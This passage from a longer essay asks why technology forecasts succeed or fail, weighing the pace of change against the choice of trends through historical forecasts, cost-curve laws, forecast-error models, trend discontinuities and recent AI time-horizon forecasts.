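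In *PREDICTION*, a December message to the Extropians list, Gregory Sullivan (1996) recommended Stine's article to anyone who liked to put dates on the singularity. He found in it many of the singularity's key ideas and a lesson in how badly simple extrapolation can go wrong. But he thought its forecast about life expectancy might still prove largely accurate if nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) succeeded quickly.

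Sullivan was less fair to other forecasters. He called the United Nations' population projections just as "bogus" as Stine's, but the UN's 1996 projection for 2025 was about 8.0 billion, close to the actual figure of about 8.2 billion. Unlike Stine, who extrapolated from the shape of a curve, the UN's demographers worked from births and deaths.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who was finishing *The Spike*, a book about the singularity, answered the same afternoon. He had recently asked Stine about his "absurd hyper-predictions", and Stine had replied only that science fiction was *still* too conservative. Stine had used that claim as the title of a sequel, Stine (1985), in *State of the Art*, but the sequel was much milder than its title. When Broderick (1997) posted a passage from his book to the list, he pointed out that the sequel left out the most preposterous curves and predicted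 only that in a hundred years people everywhere would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

Broderick thought a plausible future might resemble Stine's, but 50 or 100 years later. This is a weak defence because a forecaster who may move a missed date by a century can hardly be wrong, and the date was the one thing the curve was supposed to provide.

His explanation of the failure was better. He wrote that Stine had joined up several separate histories, such as those of the horse, the train and the rocket, and that there was no guarantee that another would follow. He compared the extrapolation to expecting a runner to finish a mile in a tenth of a second because athletes keep breaking records. But the same description fits computing, where relays gave way to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, and its curve kept rising long after the one for speed had levelled off. In a 1995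 talk described in Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), Vinge said that lasting trends are usually made of many levelling curves, with each new technology taking over as the last one fades. Stine had said the same about vehicles. A forecaster who relies on this pattern needs a reason beyond the curve itself to expect the next technology.

### Energy, space and a telephone in brackets

Professional energy forecasters made a smaller version of Stine's mistake. American energy use grew by about 3.4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973. At that rate the country would have used 2.5 times as much energy in 2000 as in 1973, but it used only 1.3 times as much. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed long-range forecasts of American energy use in 2000 in *What Can History Teach Us?*. Most of those made from 1950 to 1980 were too high, and the forecasters were too sure of them. They had underestimated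 surprises that their models left out, above all how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s.

Forecasters watched total energy use, but its growth slowed because the energy needed to produce a dollar's worth of goods fell, and few of them were tracking that. Anyone could have calculated this ratio from published figures, though in 1965 nobody had a good reason to expect it to fall so fast. The direction of the errors also fits Chislenko's complaint about trends near their peak. In 1973 the economist Hans Landsberg found that forecasts from the 1960s for 1970 had been too low, and forecasters caught up with the growth just as it was about to slow.

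The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill made the best-known forecasts of space settlement. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) wrote that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient places to live in space within two decades. In *The Futurist*, O'Neill (1976) described a colony of 10,000 people that might orbit the Earth by 1990 and pay for itself by building solar power stations. According to The Space Review, *National Geographic* published Isaac Asimov's account of life in a space colony fifty years in the future for the American bicentennial in July 1976. About ten people were living in orbit when those fifty years ended this summer.

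O'Neill based his case on engineering and costs, not on extending a trend. But he also studied why earlier forecasters had failed, and concluded that they had expected too much social change and too little technology, especially in space flight. Luu observes in *Futurist predictions* that O'Neill tried to do the opposite. In effect, he extended a trend in other people's errors, and that trend did not continue either.

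The measure O'Neill needed was already available. According to *After Skylab, 1973-1991*, NASA's contractors employed 377,000 people on its work in the mid-1960s and only 100,000 by October 1973. Rockets could still have improved, but the funding for that improvement was shrinking before he published his first article. This is a good case for the trend-selection objection because a critic could have named the neglected trend in 1974.

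Forecasters erred in the other direction with the mobile phone, underestimating a technology that now has more subscriptions than the world has people. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the best-known professional forecast of its time, from the Hudson Institute, a research organization Kahn had co-founded. The economist John Kay came across the institute's forecasts thirty years later. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) was amused that the institute had expected personal pagers but treated the mobile phone as a far-fetched extra, adding in brackets "perhaps even two-way pocket phones".

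Kahn and Wiener had thought of the mobile phone but missed its importance. No trend line could have corrected them, since almost nobody had one yet. Much the same happened with the internet, which Scientific American says not even Asimov saw coming. Kahn and Wiener listed cheap worldwide communication and the spread of business computers as separate items, and both forecasts came true. They underrated the combination of the two in a device that nearly everyone carries.

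### A hundred innovations

Individual cases can illustrate either kind of error, and a writer can pick the most entertaining ones, so it is fairer to score a whole list of forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's book lists 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century. Richard Albright had a panel judge them for his paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

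*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently rated each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business computing, direct satellite broadcasting and lasers. The lowest-rated were human hibernation, which was on the list twice, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

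Kahn and Wiener had expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they considered the innovations on the main list more than 83 per cent likely, and concludes that they were badly overconfident.

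About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing easier to predict. It probably helped, because a forecaster could get a great deal right by assuming that electronics would keep getting cheaper. But some of the forecasts were also easy, such as the one that most large companies would have computers, since many already had them in 1967. Nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each forecast seemed, so nobody can now tell whether computing was more predictable or its forecasts were just safer.

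The failures don't divide neatly into trends that changed course and trends the forecasters missed. When Kahn and Wiener predicted nuclear excavation, they were extending a live American programme that the government abandoned in the 1970s. Their prediction of hibernation had no trend behind it. A list like theirs also hides underestimates, because every item predicts that something will happen and can be wrong only if it doesn't. The pocket phone would therefore count as a success, although the forecasters had barely believed in it.

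### Three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wanted to study forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score their forecasts. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and left out their stories. The table covers forecasts for at least 30 years ahead and omits ambiguous cases and near misses.

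| | All forecasts | Technology only | Difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The last column matters most for Chislenko's objection. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 3 meant speculative but "on trend", 4 meant above the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 meant that there was no trend to go on. The difficult forecasts are those rated 4 or 5, which are roughly the ones that went beyond the trend. Across the three writers, 25 of the 62 difficult forecasts (40 per cent) came true, compared with 45 per cent of the rest, so staying close to the trend apparently helped very little.

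Hindsight may have biased that comparison, however. Arb's scorers knew how each forecast had turned out when they judged its difficulty, and they called the top grade "prescient". They may have given that grade to a bold forecast that came true and dismissed an equally bold one that failed as odd. Scorers who didn't know the outcomes might have graded difficulty quite differently.

Some of the mistakes clearly came from extending fashionable trends that did not continue. In 1964, five years after the first hovercraft crossed the English Channel, Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly on air, a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but that year there were two American landers on the planet. Heinlein's failed predictions included a lot of outlandish space travel. Asimov did well when he resisted the excitement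 about spaceflight. Three years after Gagarin's flight, he correctly predicted that only uncrewed craft would have landed on Mars by 2014.

Asimov also did well on population. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, writing in Scientific American, judged slightly more than half of Asimov's 50 or so forecasts for 2014 correct, and was most impressed that Asimov had picked population growth as the force that would dominate the period. Asimov expected 6.5 billion people, and there were about 7.3 billion. Extending the growth rate of 1964 would have given nearly 9 billion. He correctly guessed that growth would slow, but overestimated how much.

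Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", which is generous. Luu objects that Arb counted vague statements as clear successes, including one about what "may well" happen and several questions about computers in sport. Karnofsky's percentages also leave out near misses, which Luu would count as failures. If every ambiguous forecast and near miss counted as wrong, the combined score would fall from 44 to 37 per cent. The choice of writers isn't quite neutral either, since science fiction whose imagined future soon looked silly may have had less chance of becoming a classic.

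### Futurists by method

Dan Luu, a programmer, published a harsher assessment in 2022. He assessed the forecasters on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check, and he read each prediction strictly as written. All of these forecasters did badly. He then added people he remembered as having been right, to find methods that worked.

| Forecaster | Method, as Luu describes it | Correct |
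|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Exponential progress, great faith in quantum technology | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Exponential or faster progress in almost everything | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | Existing trends, with less exaggeration | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Deep knowledge of software, and watching what was catching on | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Betting against other people's rash predictions | 100% |

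Alvin Toffler is the futurist who best fits Chislenko's description, but he got no accuracy percentage because most of his predictions were too vague to score. His *Future Shock* (1970) argued that change was speeding up so much that it made people ill. One of his main examples was the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Stine's curve showed the same trend, but the year before the book came out, Apollo 10 had set a speed record that still stands. Luu writes that Toffler tended to call a trend important just when it was about to stop.

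Kurzweil revived another of Stine's curves, the one for life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year, so that people's remaining life would stop shrinking. According to Luu, the actual yearly gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had started from too high a figure and also expected it to rise. On computer chips he had good data but ignored what engineers knew. Luu recalls that university courses at the time already taught why chips would soon stop getting faster at the old rate.

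Dixon instead made the mistake Chislenko complained of, failing to consider how trends interact. In 1998 he predicted, roughly correctly, that telephone lines would keep getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. They didn't, because people with mobile phones hardly needed more lines at home. Dixon had also expected mobiles to spread rapidly, but didn't consider how this would affect demand for home lines.

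Kurzweil's record shows why these scores need careful handling. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and got 7 per cent. Volunteers who scored his 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Stuart Armstrong, who organized the scoring, concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at self-assessment. Many of his failed predictions were merely early. Luu marked down his forecasts of telephones that translate and machines that transcribe speech for deaf people because neither worked well by 2010, but both are now common.

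The evidence for the contrast between methods is weaker than the evidence for the low scores. Luu acknowledges that he chose Yegge and Caplan because he already thought they had done well. Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about his own industry five or ten years ahead. Caplan's figure is his own tally of 23 bets, and he could decline any bet he disliked. Caplan's success doesn't show that it is safe to expect no change. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Wise also found that expertise in the subject made no difference, which conflicts with Luu's main conclusion that good forecasters share a knowledge of the details.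 Wise's sample was broader, and he didn't pick his experts for having been right.

### Where the curve held

If forecasters failed mainly by extending trends that were near their peak, their predicted dates should usually be too early. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is evidence against the simplest form of Chislenko's complaint, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers can't measure timing errors for events that never happen, such as infinite speed and colonies in orbit.

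Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting *when*. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others, but they couldn't tell why from their data. One likely reason is that companies had strong motives to keep paying for faster and cheaper computers, while nobody had similar motives to pay for faster passenger travel.

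Broderick's book gives the example of the largest known prime number (a number divisible only by 1 and itself), whose size had risen steadily since 1951 as computers improved. In 1997 someone estimated that a prime with a million digits would be found within a decade. It took two years, and the prime had more than two million digits, because thousands of volunteers had begun to pool their computers over the internet. Greg Jones, an engineer, then extended the trend with that change included and estimated a nearly 80 per cent chance of finding a three-million-digit prime by November 2001. On the 14th of that month, a volunteer's computer found a prime with just over four million digits.

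## How far ahead do measured technology trends predict?

Some trends, such as the growth of the largest known prime, continued for decades after people noticed them, while others stopped soon after someone extrapolated them. To find out how well extrapolation works in general, researchers need many measured trends and a fixed rule for extending them, so that nobody can pick only the cases where extrapolation worked. The most useful records for this give the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product each year.

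### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but researchers now also use the name for any cost that falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = c₀ × e^(−rt).

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If N is that total,

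cost = c₁ × N^(−w).

The rules suggest different causes of progress. Under Moore's law, progress comes with time, whatever anyone does. People usually take Wright's law to mean that manufacturers learn by making things, so a government that buys more solar panels now would make later ones cheaper.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting: for every technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each rule to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They expressed the errors as ratios.

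Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. One rule, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted past costs well, but it had more constants to adjust and had fitted the noise in the data. Its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal explained why the two laws might be hard to tell apart. Suppose that the total number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years and that their cost falls by 10 per cent a year. Then the cost falls by about 27 per cent with each doubling, and both laws describe the same curve. Their predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If the next doubling took six years, Moore's law would still predict a fall of 10 per cent a year, but Wright's would predict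 only about 5 per cent. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data contained too few exceptions to separate the laws.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They tested Wright's law using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Even so, its forecasts were about as accurate as those from a simple time trend.

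To apply Wright's law, a forecaster must also decide what counts as production of the same thing. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) studied electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. The two main commercial types use different materials and manufacturing methods. If a forecaster counts them together, building more of one type lowers the predicted cost of the other, even if nobody builds any of the second type. Counting Chinese and Western machines separately changes the forecast again. Atouife and Jenkins found that equally reasonable choices led to widely different costs, so a forecaster can have the right trend and still go wrong by applying it to the wrong group of machines.

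### How the error grows

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a measure of how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked one out for Moore's law by treating cost as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. It is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, and K, the volatility, is their standard deviation. If K is 0.1, the cost usually ends the year within about 10 per cent of where the drift alone would have put it. A bad year doesn't correct itself, because the next year starts from the worse position.

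To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extend it from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks keep arriving. If they are independent, their variances add up, giving τK² after τ years.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. Its variance is K²/m, and the same mistake repeats every year, so it contributes τ²K²/m.

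Adding these and taking the square root gives the typical error in the logarithm of cost:

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far forward as the record goes back (τ = m). For longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress. The paper's full formula also multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate K too, but with 20 years of data this makes little difference.

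The table gives the typical error for K = 0.1 and m = 20. A factor of 2 means the true cost is typically double or half the forecast. About a third of forecasts will miss by more than the factor shown.

| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The right-hand column is more realistic. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. They added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The model then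 fitted the errors at almost every forecast distance from one to twenty years. But the average estimate from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low, so 0.63 may be compensating for some other fault in the model.

Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the forecasts. This is the direction Chislenko would have expected if people extend trends that are about to peak. The evidence is limited because few of the records are long enough to test such distant forecasts.

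The test also slightly favored extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including American nuclear power, which became more expensive. They used each technology's whole record to decide which to drop, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave out nuclear power.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a good record. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by roughly 10 per cent a year. Extending that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 money. Their formula gives a typical range of 5 to 42 cents, and about a 5 per cent chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The price has fallen by well over half since 2013. An investor could use such a forecast, though a reliable single figure would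 be more useful.

### Do faster technologies hide the future sooner?

In this formula, forecast error grows smoothly, with no point at which prediction suddenly fails. The formula doesn't include the speed of improvement, but speed is related to error because, as Farmer and Lafond found, technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. The price of milk in the United States fell by about 2 per cent a year, with a volatility (K) of 0.02, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell by more than half each year on average, with a K of 0.83. Across all 53 technologies, a straight line relating volatility to speed of improvement explains 87 per cent of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

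The weakest premise of the pace explanation is that a forecaster can predict across only a fixed amount of change. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve relating volatility to speed, and combining it with the simple error formula gives a rough test of that premise. The next table shows how long the typical error takes to reach a factor of two, again assuming 20 years of data and independent shocks.

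| Yearly fall in cost | Years until the typical error reaches a factor of 2 | How many times cheaper the technology becomes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 9 |
| 10% | 24 | 11 |
| 18% | 12 | 11 |
| 39% | 4 | 8 |

The horizon in years shrinks tenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the amount of change a forecaster can predict hardly varies. With the straight line instead of the curve, forecasts for the fastest technology are worse, reaching the same error in under three years, when its cost has fallen to about a quarter of its starting level. In these data, the pace explanation's assumption of a fixed amount of change is roughly right, or even slightly overstates how much change can be predicted for fast technologies.

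However, this comparison is between different technologies, and a single technology that speeds up might not become more volatile. The pace explanation also needs change to keep accelerating, whereas the model assumes that each technology improves at a steady average rate. At a steady rate, the forecaster's horizon grows as the years pass, because the record gets longer. With K = 0.1 and independent shocks, doubling the record from 20 years to 40 reduces the typical error 30 years ahead from a factor of 2.4 to 2.1. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records did improve forecasts, at least up to 16 years of data, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies.

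Computing may be an exception to the steady rate. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. If so, Moore's law is a good approximation for only a few decades at a time.

### When a trend jumps

Under a random walk with modest yearly shocks, very large jumps are extremely unlikely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about how AI might develop, looked for such jumps and measured them in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years' progress in five and reached that level 95 years early. The group called jumps of at least 10 years substantial and those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgement, it clearly departed from a well-established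 trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. The group found 88 substantial jumps in them, of which 39 are large, but only 14 are both large and robust. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) also reports that ten events produced those 14. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages more than 2,000 years ahead. The group found no substantial jump in the energy of particle accelerators or in the capacity of telecommunications.

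Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts (2019) describes this frequency as something like an upper limit for all trends, because the group was trying to find jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some from questions on Facebook and Quora, some in return for a bounty, and some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then investigated the promising ones.

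Measuring jumps in years of progress at the old rate also makes them look enormous when the old trend was slow. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure, though it was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. People had built very little higher than the pyramids for thousands of years, so even a modest gain would have taken a very long time on that trend. By contrast, a jump of 100 years in a quantity that doubles every two years would mean a quadrillion-fold increase.

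The choice of curve matters just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. So whether the ship should have surprised anyone depends on the curve a forecaster would have chosen in 1857.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tries to correct for the way AI Impacts chose its cases. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind, and judged that 19 had made a sudden jump at some point. He called 12 of these jumps big (24 per cent of the list). He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, so that roughly one technology in ten makes a large, robust jump at some time in its history. His sample is fairer, but the judgements are his alone and based mostly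 on encyclopedia articles, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

For a forecaster, the yearly risk of a jump matters more than the total. AI Impacts' trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean a 2 per cent chance of one during a twenty-year forecast. That is probably too low for modern technology, because some of the records cover thousands of years when jumps were rare. Sempere counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and put the risk nearer 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at all, which is about 18 per cent over twenty years.

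One reader of Sempere's post objected that anyone who digs through enough archives can make almost any development look continuous. A few specialists may have watched a number rise steadily for years without knowing what it would lead to, while everyone else was surprised. The reader asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. It's fair to say that the Aztecs could not have seen the ships coming, but they had no chart of European shipping, so their surprise is not evidence that extending such a chart would have failed.

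### Steps and bursts

Two studies from 2026 look at individual records instead of average costs and find much less regular progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used distributors' catalogues of 1.74 million electronic components. For each capability, such as memory chip speed, they tracked the level that only the top 1 per cent of each year's products reached. They counted an advance whenever the record for that level rose by more than about 26 per cent. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. When they followed an advance for three years, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the improvement on average.

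Some of this unevenness comes from the method, since a record can only stay the same or rise, and a gap in the data can make several years' progress appear in one. The study doesn't compare its results with those that smooth progress would produce under the same method. Still, a trend that looks steady over thirty years may consist of a few years with gains and many with none, so a forecaster can correctly predict a decade's progress without knowing in which years it will come.

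M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the years in which each of 204 capabilities would advance. Their simple model used four facts about the past record, such as the time since the last advance. A second model added twenty more, including how many manufacturers were competing and how products below the record were changing. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked years with advances above years without. The larger model did worse in 15 of 19 test years. In the 40 cases where it estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of an advance, one occurred only 10 per cent of the time.

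Tracking more measures, as the trend-selection objection might seem to recommend, can make a forecast worse when there are few past events to learn from, and here there were about 260. But this result doesn't refute the objection, because all twenty measures came from the same catalogues. Those catalogues contain no historical sales figures or prices, and no information about what customers needed, which may drive the advances.

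Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found bursts in a much wider range of activities, including the search for superconductors, programming contests, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. Across 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, new records came in clusters with long gaps between them. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

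This clustering makes the near future easier to predict and the distant future harder. If records arrived independently, tasks that averaged 100 records would typically fall within 10 of that average. At an average of 400, they would typically fall within 20, so the spread would shrink relative to the average. Yin and Wang found instead that the spread grew roughly as fast as the average. Early luck didn't even out, and two tasks in the same field could end up with very different numbers of records.

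A random walk with steady drift behaves more like the independent case. Its shocks matter less over time, relative to total progress, so if technology costs behaved as Yin and Wang's records do, Farmer and Lafond's error bars would be too narrow for distant forecasts. But the two studies measure different things. Yin and Wang counted attempts rather than years, and they counted any improvement as a record, however small. Farmer and Lafond looked for errors that grow faster with time than their model allows and found no strong sign of them up to 20 years ahead. Their model is the better guide to the cost of a well-established product over a decade or two, but its error bars may well be too narrow for a field where each success opens the way to the next.

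### What nobody measured

All these studies depend on someone having kept a record. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of figures on both cost and production, provided the product's basic unit had stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies mainly by the availability of data. Of their 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium. The records for many of these end in the early 1970s because they come from one book that a consulting firm published in 1972.

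Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report that researchers had reliable measurements of improvement for a little over 30 kinds of technology, which together accounted for less than 15 per cent of American patents. Hardly anyone had measured long-run improvement in software or clinical medicine. Singh and colleagues sorted nearly all American patents into 1,757 groups and estimated how fast each group improves from how central its patents are in the network of citations. Their estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 229 per cent for software that manages computer networks, and most of the fastest groups are software. If these estimates are right, the measured trends leave out much of the fastest change, where the error formula would predict the shortest horizons. But Singh and colleagues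 could check their method only against the 30 or so technologies already measured, so they had to assume that the rest follow the same pattern.

Chislenko's complaint about selective attention also applies to a database of measured technologies, because its records begin only after someone has decided that a product is worth counting, and a product that hasn't been invented can't appear. Good results on such a database support the claim that people can forecast well-chosen measures, but they don't show how often the important change came from something the database didn't track.

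Even an accurate forecast of a measured trend can miss the arrival of a new technology. Farmer and Lafond's data include black-and-white television sets, whose price fell by about 7 per cent a year for two decades. A forecaster could have predicted that price quite well without learning anything from it about colour television.

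## Did recent AI forecasts miss because of speed or because of the trends chosen?

AI researchers now measure progress in their field closely, so recent AI forecasts can help separate the two explanations. If change is too fast to predict, forecasters should miss even on well-chosen measures. If the problem is that they follow the wrong trends, their forecasts on those measures should be accurate, and the surprises should come from developments they weren't tracking.

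### Vinge's dates in December 2026

In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it had not appeared by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That second forecast has four years left.

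That range depended on a guess about the brain as well as on the trend in hardware. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes within 20 years and the second in 66, which would delay parity until 2058. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, the singularity might never happen.

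The event Vinge predicted has not happened yet, since today's best systems surpass people at only some kinds of intellectual work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026) calls them superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

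Some forecasters now expect superhuman intelligence well before 2030, the end of Vinge's range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Vinge may be right about 2030, but he was less accurate about how superhuman intelligence would be reached. He thought it very likely that linking people closely to computers would be a much easier way to get there than building it from scratch. The systems that have come closest are neural networks that companies trained as standalone programs.

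One correct date would not show that his method was good, because so many people have offered dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking, the earliest from the 1950s. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away, which matches the popular joke that it always is. The data didn't support another joke, that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

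A forecaster who says "in twenty years" in every decade isn't following any trend, so neither the speed of progress nor the choice of trends explains the mistake. Vinge did somewhat better, since he named a trend and gave a range of 12 to 37 years. Anyone who gave the popular answer in 1993 would have expected AI between 2008 and 2018.

### Twenty months of one trend

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Human working time is used here as a measure of difficulty, so a model with a one-hour horizon may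 finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

The best model's horizon was then about an hour. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but faster in the last year of the record, about every 3.5 months. A forecaster who wanted a figure for November 2026, twenty months later, could have extended either rate:

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(20/D),

where D is the doubling time in months.

| Part of the record extended | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
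|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 3.5 months | 52 hours |

That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecast from the long record was almost four times too low, and the one from the short record was about twice too high. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months requires a doubling every 4.2 months.

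Here the measure was well chosen and the slope changed, which fits the pace explanation. The miss is also about normal for a trend this fast. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors gives a typical error of a factor of 3.4 after twenty months for a technology as volatile as DNA sequencing, with six years of data. But METR's record had looked smooth until 2025, so a forecaster who judged its volatility from the past would have expected a much smaller error.

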